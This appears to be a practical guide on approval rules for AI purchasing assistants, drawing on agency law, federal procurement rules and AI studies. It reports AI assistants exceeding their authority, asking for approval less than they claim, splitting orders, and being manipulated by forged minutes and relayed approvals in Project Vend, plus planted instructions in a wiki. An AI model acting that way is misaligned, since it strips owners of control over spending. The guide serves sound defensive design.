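Agreeing with the annotators doesn't show that a model is responding to the right things. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for certain words, such as risky-sounding ones. It agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more often than any other model, but raising the stakes never changed how often it acted. Pochampally also put the same decisions to the models in five equivalent formats, and the wording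 shifted one model's rate of acting by as much as 52.5 percentage points.

For someone choosing an assistant, the most important finding is that models ask for approval less often when doing a task than they say they would. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model stopped to ask less often than it had said it would when judging a proposed action. Flash-Lite went from asking 47.5 per cent of the time to 4.2 per cent, and the related Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40 to 6.7 per cent. The cause of the drop is unknown because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways, including that they never mentioned permission and that the model had to devise the action itself. Still, an owner learns little by asking an assistant whether it would check before buying a $900 printer, and a better test is to have it attempt the purchase with a dummy account.

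Written rules helped a great deal. Pochampally gave three of the models cases in which a stated policy settled whether to act or ask. When the policies were in ordinary language, the models' accuracy was between 97.3 and 100 per cent, averaged across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also got all 17 decisions right in a simulated shop. These results come from only three models and clear-cut cases, so they don't guarantee the same accuracy over a year of office purchases. They do suggest that much of the trouble comes from vague instructions, which a firm can fix.

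Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied what assistants do when nobody has spelled out the limits. They collected 44 real cases in which an assistant had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench. In one of their examples, a woman asks her assistant to suggest emails to delete, and it deletes some of them. They tested four models on every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software set-ups, for a total of 6,864 runs.

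The assistants exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one such overstep, but that is too gloomy for ordinary errands, because they built the tasks from known failures and added pressures that might tempt an assistant to go too far. Their comparisons between runs are more useful:

- Finishing the job was no sign of good behaviour. Among completed tasks, 19.1 per cent included an unauthorised action.
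- More reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.
- In matched tasks, everyday pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the assistant's path, at 23.5 against 17.6 per cent.
- Assistants that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest.

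The gap between assistants that consulted the user and those that didn't remained after the researchers controlled for the model, software, effort level and type of task. But this doesn't prove that consulting caused the better behaviour. Assistants may be more likely to ask when a limit is obvious, and obvious limits are also the easiest to stay within.

An assistant can also go wrong on a task it has permission to do if the task turns out to be impossible or unwise. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the assistant should act on one version and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models succeeded at 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1 per cent of those they shouldn't. They were no more likely to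 hold back when the task would change something, such as by sending an email, than when it only required finding information.

Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. These models all date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

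### When to ask during a longer task

A purchase like fitting out a meeting room takes many steps, and a request for approval at the end may come too late to save much work. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise AI assistants that asked for approval only when they had finished. Seven disliked the arrangement. When the result was wrong, they typically had to find the first mistake in the record, explain how to fix it, and wait while the assistant redid everything after that point. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said they might as well do the task themselves.

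Zhou and colleagues then calculated where to put the checks to minimise the average time for the whole task. Each check takes a few seconds. Checking less often saves some of that time but means more searching and repeated work if something has gone wrong. The best gap between checks depends on how reliable each step is, and small error rates add up quickly. In the study's eight-step shopping task, each step had an 87.5 per cent chance of being right, so the assistant would complete all eight without a mistake only about a third of the time.

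They tested the result on 48 people, who supervised a simulated assistant as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, compared with 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.54 per cent. The saving was about 29 per cent when the mistake came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the intermediate checks made the task 4.5 per cent slower. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

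These savings apply to tasks that go wrong. The researchers planted a mistake in six of each person's seven trials. With an assistant that seldom errs, people would usually be checking work that was already right. People were also poor judges of where checks were needed. Many thought filling a shopping cart was trivial, although assistants often failed at it.

The calculation counts only time, so it could let an assistant make a non-refundable booking without asking if stopping to ask would take a few seconds too long. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions as future work. For the meeting room, it makes sense to show the office manager the plan at the start, when a misunderstanding is easiest to correct, and to ask again just before paying for anything the firm can't return.

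### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these affect what an assistant does when its user has given no rule. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself, especially when acting with tools, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, including staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

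This guidance favours getting on with the job, within limits, but it can be hard to tell a detail from a decision. If the owner asks for "a printer for the second floor", the colour of the casing is a detail and a three-year ink contract is a decision, but a model could treat both as details it can settle itself.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the intended character and behaviour of Claude, its AI model. It gives top priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee AI, which includes letting the appropriate people stop an action. Letting people stop an action is a weaker safeguard than requiring approval beforehand, because somebody has to notice the action first.

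On most other matters, Anthropic prefers to cultivate good judgement in Claude instead of giving it strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and says they make most sense when mistakes would be very serious or judgement may not be reliable enough. Mistakes with large payments are often that serious, and the test results suggest that an assistant's judgement about them may not be reliable enough. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. Its reasoning therefore supports giving an assistant, even Claude, a written rule about money.

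### A written rule for the firm's assistant

The rule below uses a limit of $200. This is the break-even loss if the assistant is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the approver catches half its mistakes. The firm should change the figure once it has measured both rates.

1. If someone at the firm has asked for an item and the firm could lose less than $200 on it, buy it and include it in Friday's report. Count delivery, tax and any future payments.
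2. Ask permission if the firm could lose $200 or more, or if nobody asked for the action. Also ask before deleting records, sending anything outside the firm other than a routine order, or doing anything that affects a person's job or pay.
3. Never change or cancel a booking or account that belongs to someone outside the firm, even if an approver says yes.
4. If you need a fact, look for it in the firm's records and then ask for it. The answer is not permission to act.
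5. When you ask permission, describe one specific action, with the seller, the total cost, who else it affects and whether the firm can undo it. Ask a question that "yes" or "no" will settle, and say when you need the answer.
6. If a job has several steps and needs permission, show the plan before you start. Ask again just before the first step that the firm can't undo.
7. If nobody answers in time, don't act. Ask the stand-in approver once, save the basket or place a free hold, and carry on with other work. Mention any missed offer in Friday's report.

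LookOut handled silence in much the same way. It waited longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted an appointment, but if no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared from the screen.

Rule 7 will sometimes cost the firm money. If a $900 projector is on sale for $840 until six o'clock and both approvers are on a plane, the firm will pay the extra $60 the next day. The assistant still shouldn't announce that it will buy the projector at five unless somebody objects, because an approver who never sees the message hasn't agreed to anything. For deadlines the firm must not miss, such as renewing its insurance, the owner should grant a standing permission, perhaps to renew with the same insurer as long as the premium has risen by less than 10 per cent.

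## Establishing who can give approval on a person's behalf

The firm's written rule covers when its assistant should ask for approval, but the assistant also has to know whose approval counts. The office manager might approve a $3,000 laptop order, or the supplier might email saying the owner has already approved it. Sellers have long had the same problem with human buyers, and the legal solution works well for an assistant too.

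### When an order binds the firm

The standard summary of American law on this subject is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and legal scholars. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute and state law varies.

Suppose the owner tells the office manager to furnish the new office for up to $5,000, and the manager orders ten desks from a furniture supplier for $4,000. The manager has *actual authority* to place the order, which is the power a delegate has because the principal granted it, expressly or by implication. Implied authority covers whatever the job needs, such as paying for delivery. Actual authority depends on what the manager can reasonably believe the owner wants at the moment of ordering. If the owner tells the manager on Monday that the new office is canceled, the manager has no actual authority to order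 the desks on Tuesday, even if nobody has changed the budget.

Suppose the owner told the manager last week to stop buying furniture, and the manager orders the desks anyway. The supplier has filled the manager's orders for three years, the firm has paid every invoice, and nobody has told the supplier about the change. The manager still has *apparent authority*, the power an outsider may reasonably believe a delegate has because of what the principal said or did. The firm therefore owes the supplier $4,000 for the desks, though it can take the matter up with the manager.

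If the order for the same desks came instead from a sales trainee who had never bought anything for the firm, but who rang the supplier and said "I do the buying now", the firm would owe nothing, because the owner had given the supplier no reason to believe the trainee. The supplier might have a claim against the trainee, since someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If the owner saw the desks and accepted the order to keep them, that would be ratification, and the law would treat the order as though the trainee had been authorised all along.

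| Who orders the desks | What the owner has done | Must the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Told the manager to furnish the new office | Yes, because of actual authority |
| Office manager | Told the manager to stop, but didn't tell the supplier | Yes, because of apparent authority |
| Sales trainee | Nothing | No |
| Sales trainee | Learned the facts and kept the desks | Yes, because of ratification |

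A delegate can't create authority by claiming to have it, however convincingly. A supplier's belief that a firm's trainee has authority must trace back to something the principal said or did. To be sure, the supplier has to ask someone else at the firm who is in a position to know.

Principals can give people apparent authority without meaning to. An owner who gives someone the title of purchasing manager, or a company card, signals to suppliers that this person can probably buy things for the firm. Silence can also create apparent authority, so if the owner learns that a supplier takes a trainee for the firm's buyer and doesn't correct the mistake, the firm may have to pay for the trainee's next order.

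The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI assistant can do a delegate's work without legally being an agent. On that view, an order from the firm's assistant is the firm's own order, and the owner may not be able to avoid being bound by it by showing that the assistant broke an internal rule. The commentary is much older than assistants that can place orders, and courts may come to treat them differently.

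### Writing the list of approvers

An assistant can check an approval as a careful supplier would, provided it can trace the approval back to something the principal has written down. The owner should first name the principal. For office purchases, the principal is the firm. If the owner asks the same assistant to book a family holiday, the principal is the owner, so the assistant shouldn't use the firm's card or ask its finance manager for approval.

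The owner should then list the approvers by role and subject. The firm's list might look like this:

| Subject | Approver | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies, furniture and equipment | Office manager | Finance manager |
| Software, insurance and professional services | Finance manager | Owner |
| New suppliers and changes to a supplier's bank details | Finance manager | Owner |
| Job offers, pay and dismissals | Owner | None |
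| Changes to this list | Owner | None |

The list names roles, so the owner doesn't have to rewrite it whenever somebody leaves, but the firm also needs a record of who holds each role. Dividing the list by subject keeps approval on one subject from counting as approval on another. For example, the office manager knows which chairs the firm needs but has no say over salaries. The finished list also needs amounts, which depend on the firm's spending limits. The last row matters most, because anyone who can change the list can make themselves an approver for everything else.

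An approval should count only if it comes through an agreed channel. At the firm, this could be the approvals page of its accounting software, where each approver has their own login. If someone says yes in a chat or in person, the assistant can send them a link to the page. If the firm accepted approvals through any channel, an impostor would only need to break into the weakest one. The firm also needs a fallback for when the software is down, such as a call from the finance manager to a number already on file.

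People tend to improvise when an approver is ill or on holiday, so the list should name deputies in advance. A deputy's power should start when the approver or the owner records the absence and end on a stated date. Deputies shouldn't be able to appoint other deputies. Agency law similarly requires a delegate to get the principal's permission before passing the job on. No deputy can approve job offers or changes to the list, so these wait until the owner is back. If the owner might be away for months, the firm should arrange something more formal with its lawyer.

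If two approvers disagree, the refusal should stand until the owner decides. The assistant should mention any earlier refusal when it asks someone else, or an employee could keep asking until one approver agreed. If the firm wants two people to approve something, both have to approve the same seller, items and total. For example, if the finance manager approves a lease at $12,000 and the price then rises to $12,600, the finance manager has to approve the new price even if the owner already has.

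Every permission should have an expiry date. A standing permission might last until the owner's yearly review of the list, and a confirmation might lapse after two working days. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly requires the assistant and the user to agree on what the assistant may do and spend, and on a time after which it must stop until somebody confirms a new agreement.

A principal can usually revoke a delegate's actual authority at any time, but the change takes effect only when the delegate has notice of it. To revoke an AI assistant's authority, the owner should change its instructions and also remove its access to the card, in case the assistant is partway through a job or has already passed some of the work to another system.

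When the office manager leaves, their actual authority ends, but their apparent authority can continue if a supplier hasn't heard and reasonably believes they can still place orders. On the manager's last day, the firm should also write to every supplier the manager dealt with to say who will place orders from now on, and close the manager's accounts with online shops. It should do the same if it replaces its AI assistant, because a shop may still have the old assistant's login and the firm's card number.

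### "Dana says it's fine to pay the $9,000"

Dana is having her kitchen refitted, and her assistant pays the bills once she has confirmed them. If an email arrives from the kitchen company's address saying "Dana says it's fine to pay the $9,000," the assistant shouldn't pay.

The email is evidence that Dana may have approved something, but it isn't her approval, because she didn't send it and the kitchen company can't approve payments for her. The sender may be honest but mistaken. Dana may have said that $9,000 sounded fine as an estimate, agreed to pay it once the cupboards were in, or changed her mind since. The sender may also be a thief who has broken into the company's email and knows a large payment is due.

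The assistant should check with Dana in a way that doesn't depend on the email:

1. Leave the payment alone, and don't ask the sender whether the message is genuine. An impostor would say yes.
2. Contact Dana through the app or phone number she gave when she set up the assistant. Ignore any number or link in the email.
3. Show her the actual payment: "Pay Northside Kitchens $9,000 as a deposit, to an account you haven't used before. Yes or no?"
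4. Pay only if she says yes to those details. If she doesn't answer, tell the kitchen company that the payment is waiting for her approval.

The question should mention the new bank account because it may be the only sign of fraud. If asked only "Did you approve the $9,000?", Dana could easily say yes because she had approved paying it to a different account.

Checking with Dana costs little compared with the amount at stake. If each question costs $2 of her time and she always spots a false request, asking saves money on average when more than one in 4,500 such messages is false.

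The same message from Dana's husband's phone would still only be a report of what she had said. Being an approver for groceries wouldn't let him approve kitchen spending. If Dana has made him an approver for the kitchen too, he can approve the payment himself through the agreed channel, regardless of what she says about it.

### Whose instructions count with Claude and OpenAI's models

AI companies have had to decide whose instructions their models should follow, and their answers resemble agency law. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes three kinds of "principal": Anthropic itself; operators, who build products or services on Claude; and users, who talk to it. The term is broader here than in agency law because it covers anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to. If the firm sets up a purchasing assistant on Claude, the firm is the operator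 and the office manager is a user. Both are principals in Anthropic's sense, but under agency law only the firm is the principal for the purchase.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator roughly like a relatively trusted employer. Unless the operator says otherwise, Claude should give a user the trust due to an adult member of the public. A firm using Claude must therefore list its approvers in the operator's instructions, since Claude has no other reason to treat one employee as the finance manager and another as a trainee. Operators can also tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupation. That might suit a service for nurses, but it would be dangerous for an assistant that pays bills.

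Everything else that reaches Claude, including emails, documents, search results and tool outputs, is information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but it shouldn't simply follow them. For the kitchen payment, the email can give Claude a reason to ask Dana, but Claude can't treat it as her answer.

Anthropic asks Claude to be more cautious with messages that would loosen its limits than with messages that would tighten them. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator and asks Claude to be more careful, Claude can comply, because it would do the same if the user asked. The firm could treat payments similarly, letting any staff member tell the assistant to hold a payment but only a listed approver release it. Someone could abuse this to delay an urgent bill, so the approver should hear about every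 hold immediately.

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, then the developer's instructions and the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, but someone who has authority can delegate it to them. For example, the owner could tell the assistant to pay any invoice that the finance manager has marked as approved in the accounting software, and the assistant could then treat that mark as approval. The risk is that someone may tamper with the source. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but the page includes an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication, so the assistant should stop and ask the user.

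These rules are from October 2025. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how models should explain their limits. The notes also list smaller edits, but no change to whose instructions count.

An approval may also arrive through another AI system. Suppose the firm has a purchasing assistant that negotiates with suppliers and a payment assistant that sends the money. The purchasing assistant tells the payment assistant that the owner has approved $9,000. It can't approve $9,000 itself, so its message is only a report, like the kitchen company's email. The payment assistant should look for the owner's yes on the approvals page. Passing the message through three more assistants wouldn't make it stronger evidence of approval, because each would only repeat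 the one before.

Anthropic comes close to this position in its rules for a Claude system that gives work to other copies of Claude, known as subagents. The system in charge treats whatever the subagents send back as information, not instructions. But it acts as the subagents' operator or user, so they have reason to do what it asks, and they may act on its mistaken belief that the owner has approved a payment. OpenAI partly addresses this risk by requiring every subagent to work within the limits of the original agreement, which only the original user or developer can widen. If the owner set a maximum of $5,000, no message between assistants can raise it to $9,000.

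Models don't always follow these documents, so a firm should also set its payment software to block any payment without approval from someone on its list of approvers.

### What happened in Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows what can happen when AI models handle questions of authority on their own. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put Claude in charge of it under the name Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. It eventually ran machines in New York and London as well.

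Claudius also got a boss, a second AI system called Seymour Cash, which was nominally the shop's approver. Cash announced that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50 per cent.

Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, its CEO. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so its review was only partly independent.

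Anthropic held a vote to choose a name for the shop's CEO, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without any evidence. When somebody then proposed "Big Mihir" instead, Claudius confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected to run the business. The people overseeing the project had to give the job back to Cash.

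A claim about a vote is a relayed approval, in this case from dozens of people. Claudius could have asked the project's overseers, who had already chosen Cash for the post. The firm's list avoids this problem because only the owner can change it, so nobody can join it by winning a vote in a chat channel.

Claudius made the job offer after an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. It asked the employee to act as its security officer and began to negotiate pay, offering $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's legal minimum. Claudius replied that the hire "would need CEO approval anyway". It should have checked for that approval before naming a wage, because someone who didn't know how the shop worked might have taken the offer seriously.

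The CEO's approval might not have helped, because an approver with full authority over a subject can still approve something illegal. When an engineer suggested fixing a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. An American law of 1958 bans such contracts, and the plan stopped only because another member of staff knew about the law.

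Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to trick the shop, as Joanna Stern described in the newspaper in December 2025. Her colleague Katherine Long gave Claudius a document meant to prove that the shop was a public-benefit company with a mission to bring joy to the Journal's staff. She added forged minutes of a board meeting at which the directors had supposedly suspended the CEO's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed both documents on to Cash, who eventually accepted them, and everything in the machine became free.

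The forgery worked because Claudius and Cash judged the papers by their contents, and anyone can now produce a convincing record of a meeting in a minute or two. They needed to check whether the papers came from somebody who could remove the CEO's powers, and they could have done so by messaging the people who had installed the CEO.

Many of the shop's testers were trying to trick it, Anthropic hadn't added any special defences, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. An ordinary office would see fewer attempts at deception, and a current model might resist more of them. But it's still worth copying one of the project's safeguards, which was to deny Claudius access to a payment system so that it always had to check with a human before buying anything. The problems came from decisions that didn't require this check, such as refunds, prices, job offers and promises to customers.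 A firm that requires approval only for payments would leave those decisions unchecked too.

The company also found that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among its most effective changes. Claudius had to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic.

### Impersonated bosses and suppliers

Criminals have claimed false authority for years, mostly without AI. In *business email compromise*, a thief breaks into or imitates the email account of someone the victim trusts and asks for a payment. The thief may pose as the chief executive with a secret deal to close, or as a supplier whose bank details have changed. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 counted 21,442 such complaints, with losses of about $2.77 billion, an average of about $129,000 each. The true losses are probably higher,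 because the figures cover only cases reported to the FBI.

Supplier fraud is especially hard to spot because most of the details are true. The firm did buy the desks and does owe $4,000, and only the account number is false. An assistant that checks the amount against the order would find nothing wrong, so the firm's list makes a change of bank details a separate subject with its own approver.

Recognizing someone's face and voice is no longer much protection either. In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The employee suspected fraud, but a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues removed those doubts. According to Hong Kong police, everyone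 else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud when checking with head office.

The employee was right to doubt the message and want a second source, but the criminals supplied that too. If the employee had hung up and rung the chief financial officer on the number in the company directory, the fraud would very likely have failed at the first transfer. An approver who receives a surprising request should do the same, even if they recognise the face of the person asking. The call may annoy a genuine chief financial officer, so the owner should tell everyone in advance that nobody will get into trouble for making one.

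An AI assistant doesn't worry about offending the boss, and it can compare every account number with the one on file. But it may read hundreds of emails a day from people nobody at the firm has met, and as Project Vend showed, a polite lie can be enough to fool an assistant. A demand for secrecy or urgency should count against a request, because these are the usual excuses for skipping the check.

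### Accepting or rejecting an order that nobody authorised

Even with a good list, somebody will eventually buy something without permission. The US government's contracting rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), include a detailed procedure for such purchases. Only contracting officers can sign contracts for the government, and only within the powers delegated to them. Under FAR 1.602, they receive written instructions on the limits of their authority, and those limits are available to the public.

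The government has more protection than a private firm. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority. Apparent authority therefore generally doesn't bind the government. If an engineer at an agency asks a contractor for $20,000 of extra work, the contractor may do the work and find that nobody has to pay for it.

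FAR 1.602-3 calls this an unauthorised commitment, an agreement that isn't binding solely because the person who made it for the government lacked the authority to do so. An official with the necessary power can ratify it, but under the rule's long-standing text several conditions apply:

- The government has received the goods or services, or has benefited or will benefit in some other way.
- The official who ratifies it has the authority to make such a contract.
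- The contract would have been proper if a contracting officer had made it.
- A contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable and recommends payment, normally with a lawyer's agreement.
- The money is available now and was available when the commitment was made.

The government began rewriting the FAR in 2025, so a contractor with a real claim should check the agency's current text. The old conditions are still a sensible checklist for a private firm. An owner who uses them has to consider whether the firm would have said yes at the time, which is a better test than whether saying no now is awkward.

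Suppose the sales trainee orders a coffee machine for $2,600 with a two-year service plan at $40 a month, a total commitment of $3,560. The owner should first find out whether the order binds the firm. If the owner has let the trainee buy from this seller before, the trainee may have apparent authority, in which case the firm will have to pay even if the owner doesn't want the machine. If the firm's AI assistant placed the order, the owner should assume the firm is bound and check the seller's returns policy.

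If the firm can choose whether to accept the deal, nobody should use the coffee machine until the owner has decided. Using it could amount to ratification, since people can accept a deal through their conduct as well as their words. The owner also needs to see the whole agreement before deciding. A principal who ratifies without knowing an important fact, such as the existence of the service plan, may be able to undo the ratification later, but that would mean a dispute with the seller.

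The owner has to accept the whole deal or reject it. They can't keep the machine at the agreed price and reject the service plan, although they can ask the seller for a new contract without one. They should tell the seller their decision quickly, because the seller may withdraw before the firm ratifies, and silence could look like consent. A rejection should include an offer to return the machine.

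The person who made the purchase shouldn't ratify it. At the firm, whoever the list names for that subject should decide, and the record should explain why the order went ahead without permission. Under the FAR, agencies are to prevent unauthorised commitments and not let ratification encourage them. A private firm has an extra reason to be strict, because repeated ratification eventually gives the trainee the authority they at first only claimed to have. If the owner forgives the same sort of order every month, the trainee can reasonably conclude that the owner wants it to continue, and the seller that the trainee is allowed to buy.

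## Setting spending limits and separating duties

The firm's list of approvers has no amounts yet. Once the owner adds them, it becomes an *authority matrix*, a table showing which role may approve which kind of decision, up to what amount. The firm's purchasing figures are enough to estimate the right limits.

### What each limit would cost

Assume again that 2 per cent of purchases are wrong, that an approver catches half of the mistakes in the purchases they review, and that each question costs $2. Assume also that mistakes are equally common at every price and that the firm loses the full price of a wrong purchase. The firm then loses 2 per cent of unreviewed spending and 1 per cent of reviewed spending, plus $2 for every question.

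| Purchases that need a yes | Number a year | Loss on unreviewed purchases | Loss on reviewed purchases | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $24,000 | $0 | $0 | $24,000 |
| $10,000 or more | 10 | $18,040 | $2,980 | $20 | $21,040 |
| $2,000 or more | 100 | $10,840 | $6,580 | $200 | $17,620 |
| $200 or more | 600 | $3,840 | $10,080 | $1,200 | $15,120 |
| All | 3,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |

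A $200 limit costs the least of the five, but most of the saving comes from reviewing the 100 largest purchases, which takes $200 worth of attention and prevents $6,580 of losses.

The best limit changes if the assumptions do. Each row of the next table changes one of them.

| Assumption | No review | Review from $2,000 | Review from $200 | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of purchases are wrong | $12,000 | $8,910 | $8,160 | $12,000 |
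| 10% are wrong | $120,000 | $87,300 | $70,800 | $66,000 |
| The approver catches 10% of mistakes | $24,000 | $22,884 | $23,184 | $27,600 |
| Each question costs $10 | $24,000 | $18,420 | $19,920 | $42,000 |
| The firm gets back 80% of the price | $4,800 | $3,684 | $3,984 | $8,400 |

If only one estimate changes at a time, the $200 limit stays the cheapest as long as the error rate is between about 0.6 and 5 per cent, the approver catches at least 15 per cent of mistakes, or a question costs between 80 cents and $7. These ranges are wide, so the owner can start with $200 and measure the real rates later.

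The weakest assumption is that an approver catches half the mistakes no matter how many requests they get. *Approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when an approver is asked too often, could reverse the result. If the owner caught 70 per cent of mistakes when asked 100 times a year but only 50 per cent when asked 600 times, the $2,000 limit would be slightly cheaper. The firm can reduce this problem by dividing the 600 requests among several people, as the matrix does.

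### Filling in the authority matrix

Larger purchases should have more senior approvers. The office manager should approve purchases from $200 up to $2,000, being the best judge of most supplies and furniture, and the owner would add little beyond a delay. From $2,000, the finance manager should approve, because a few purchases of that size in one month can leave the firm short of cash. Purchases of $10,000 or more need approval from both the finance manager and the owner. There are only ten a year, so adding the owner's approval costs $20, and it would save $1,490 if the owner caught half of the mistakes the finance manager missed.

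By the same arithmetic, a second approver for purchases between $2,000 and $10,000 would cost $180 and save $1,800. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because mistakes that one careful person misses tend to be hard to spot, and two approvers may each rely on the other to read the details. Double approval also requires two people to be available, so the firm reserves it for its largest purchases.

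Dividing purchases by category, as the list of approvers already does, sends each request to somebody who understands it. If there are many categories, though, people will argue about where a purchase belongs, or put it wherever approval is easiest. Two broad categories are enough for a firm with 40 staff, and a purchase that fits both should go to the finance manager.

A new supplier needs the finance manager's approval before its first order, whatever the amount. This exception to the assistant's $200 rule applies even to a $15 cable, because a false supplier that gets onto the firm's books can send invoices for years. The finance manager approves each supplier only once, and later orders follow the ordinary limits.

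When a purchase is within budget, someone has already agreed to spend money on that kind of thing, so the approver only has to judge the particular item. A purchase outside the budget also takes money from something else, so someone more senior should decide. Money left in the budget is a poor reason to approve a purchase. Carril's study of US federal buying, *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2019), treats a contract awarded in the last week of the financial year as a sign of low quality, because earlier research found that these rushed awards tended to be worse.

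Recurring payments need more care than one-off purchases of the same size, since they continue until somebody stops them. A $15-a-month subscription costs only $180 in its first year, but it should still need approval. The approver depends on the total for the first year, or for the minimum term if that is longer. A water cooler at $150 a month counts as $1,800 and goes to the office manager, while one at $180 a month counts as $2,160 and goes to the finance manager. The approval should lapse after a year unless the contract runs longer, so that somebody has to check whether the firm still uses what it is paying for.

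| Purchase | Who must say yes |
|---|---|
| Under $200 | Nobody in advance, unless one of the last three rows applies |
| $200 to under $2,000: supplies, furniture and equipment | Office manager |
| $200 to under $2,000: software, insurance and professional services | Finance manager |
| $2,000 to under $10,000 | Finance manager |
| $10,000 or more | Finance manager and owner |
| First order from a new supplier | Finance manager, as well as anyone required by the amount |
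| Outside the budget | Finance manager under $2,000; finance manager and owner from $2,000 |
| New or renewed recurring payment | Approver for the total cost; if that is under $200, the usual approver for the category |

The owner now has to answer about ten requests a year, plus a few for large purchases outside the budget. Job offers and changes to the matrix still go to the owner whatever the amount.

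Copying the limits of a much larger organisation would be a mistake. US federal buyers can make a "micro-purchase" without seeking competing quotes, and a rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the ceiling for these from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* also lists exceptions of $25,000 for some purchases inside the United States and $40,000 for some outside it. At the firm, a $15,000 limit would exempt at least 2,990 of its 3,000 purchases. The federal ceiling also concerns competition between sellers, so a purchase below it may still need approval.

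### Orders that stay just under a limit

Suppose an employee wants five chairs at $180 each. A single $900 order needs the office manager's approval, but five separate orders don't, so the assistant could buy all five chairs without asking anyone. This is called *order splitting*, and it defeats the limit even when nobody means any harm, because nobody reviews the full $900 purchase.

An AI assistant may split an order without being told to. If the accounting software rejects the $900 order and the assistant's instructions stress finishing the job, placing five small orders may seem like a sensible workaround. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, everyday pressures like these often led assistants to overstep.

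*41 U.S.C. § 1901 Simplified Acquisition Procedures* prohibits US government buyers from dividing a purchase above a set threshold into smaller ones to use a simpler procedure. The firm needs a similar rule that counts everything someone already knows a job will require as one purchase. Five chairs for a new meeting room are one purchase, even if they come from five shops. If an employee buys a chair on Monday and another employee's chair breaks on Wednesday, replacing it is a separate purchase.

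Because the rule depends on what people knew, the firm also needs a limit that software can enforce. The software can add up unapproved orders from each supplier over a rolling 30 days and require approval once the total reaches $200. The first $180 chair would go through, but the second would bring the total to $360, and the office manager would see both orders. The period should roll forward daily because, if the limit reset on the first of the month, people could get around it by ordering on the 31st and again the next morning.

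A $200 total would be too low for the stationer, from whom the firm might buy $600 of small items every month. Regular suppliers should have their own monthly allowances, set a little above what the firm normally spends with them. Someone could still spread an order across several suppliers, so the software should also cap the assistant's total unapproved spending. The firm's small purchases average $768 a working day, so a daily cap of $1,500 would leave room for busy days. Without a cap, a faulty assistant could spend $19,900 in an hour by placing a hundred $199 orders, each below the $200 limit.

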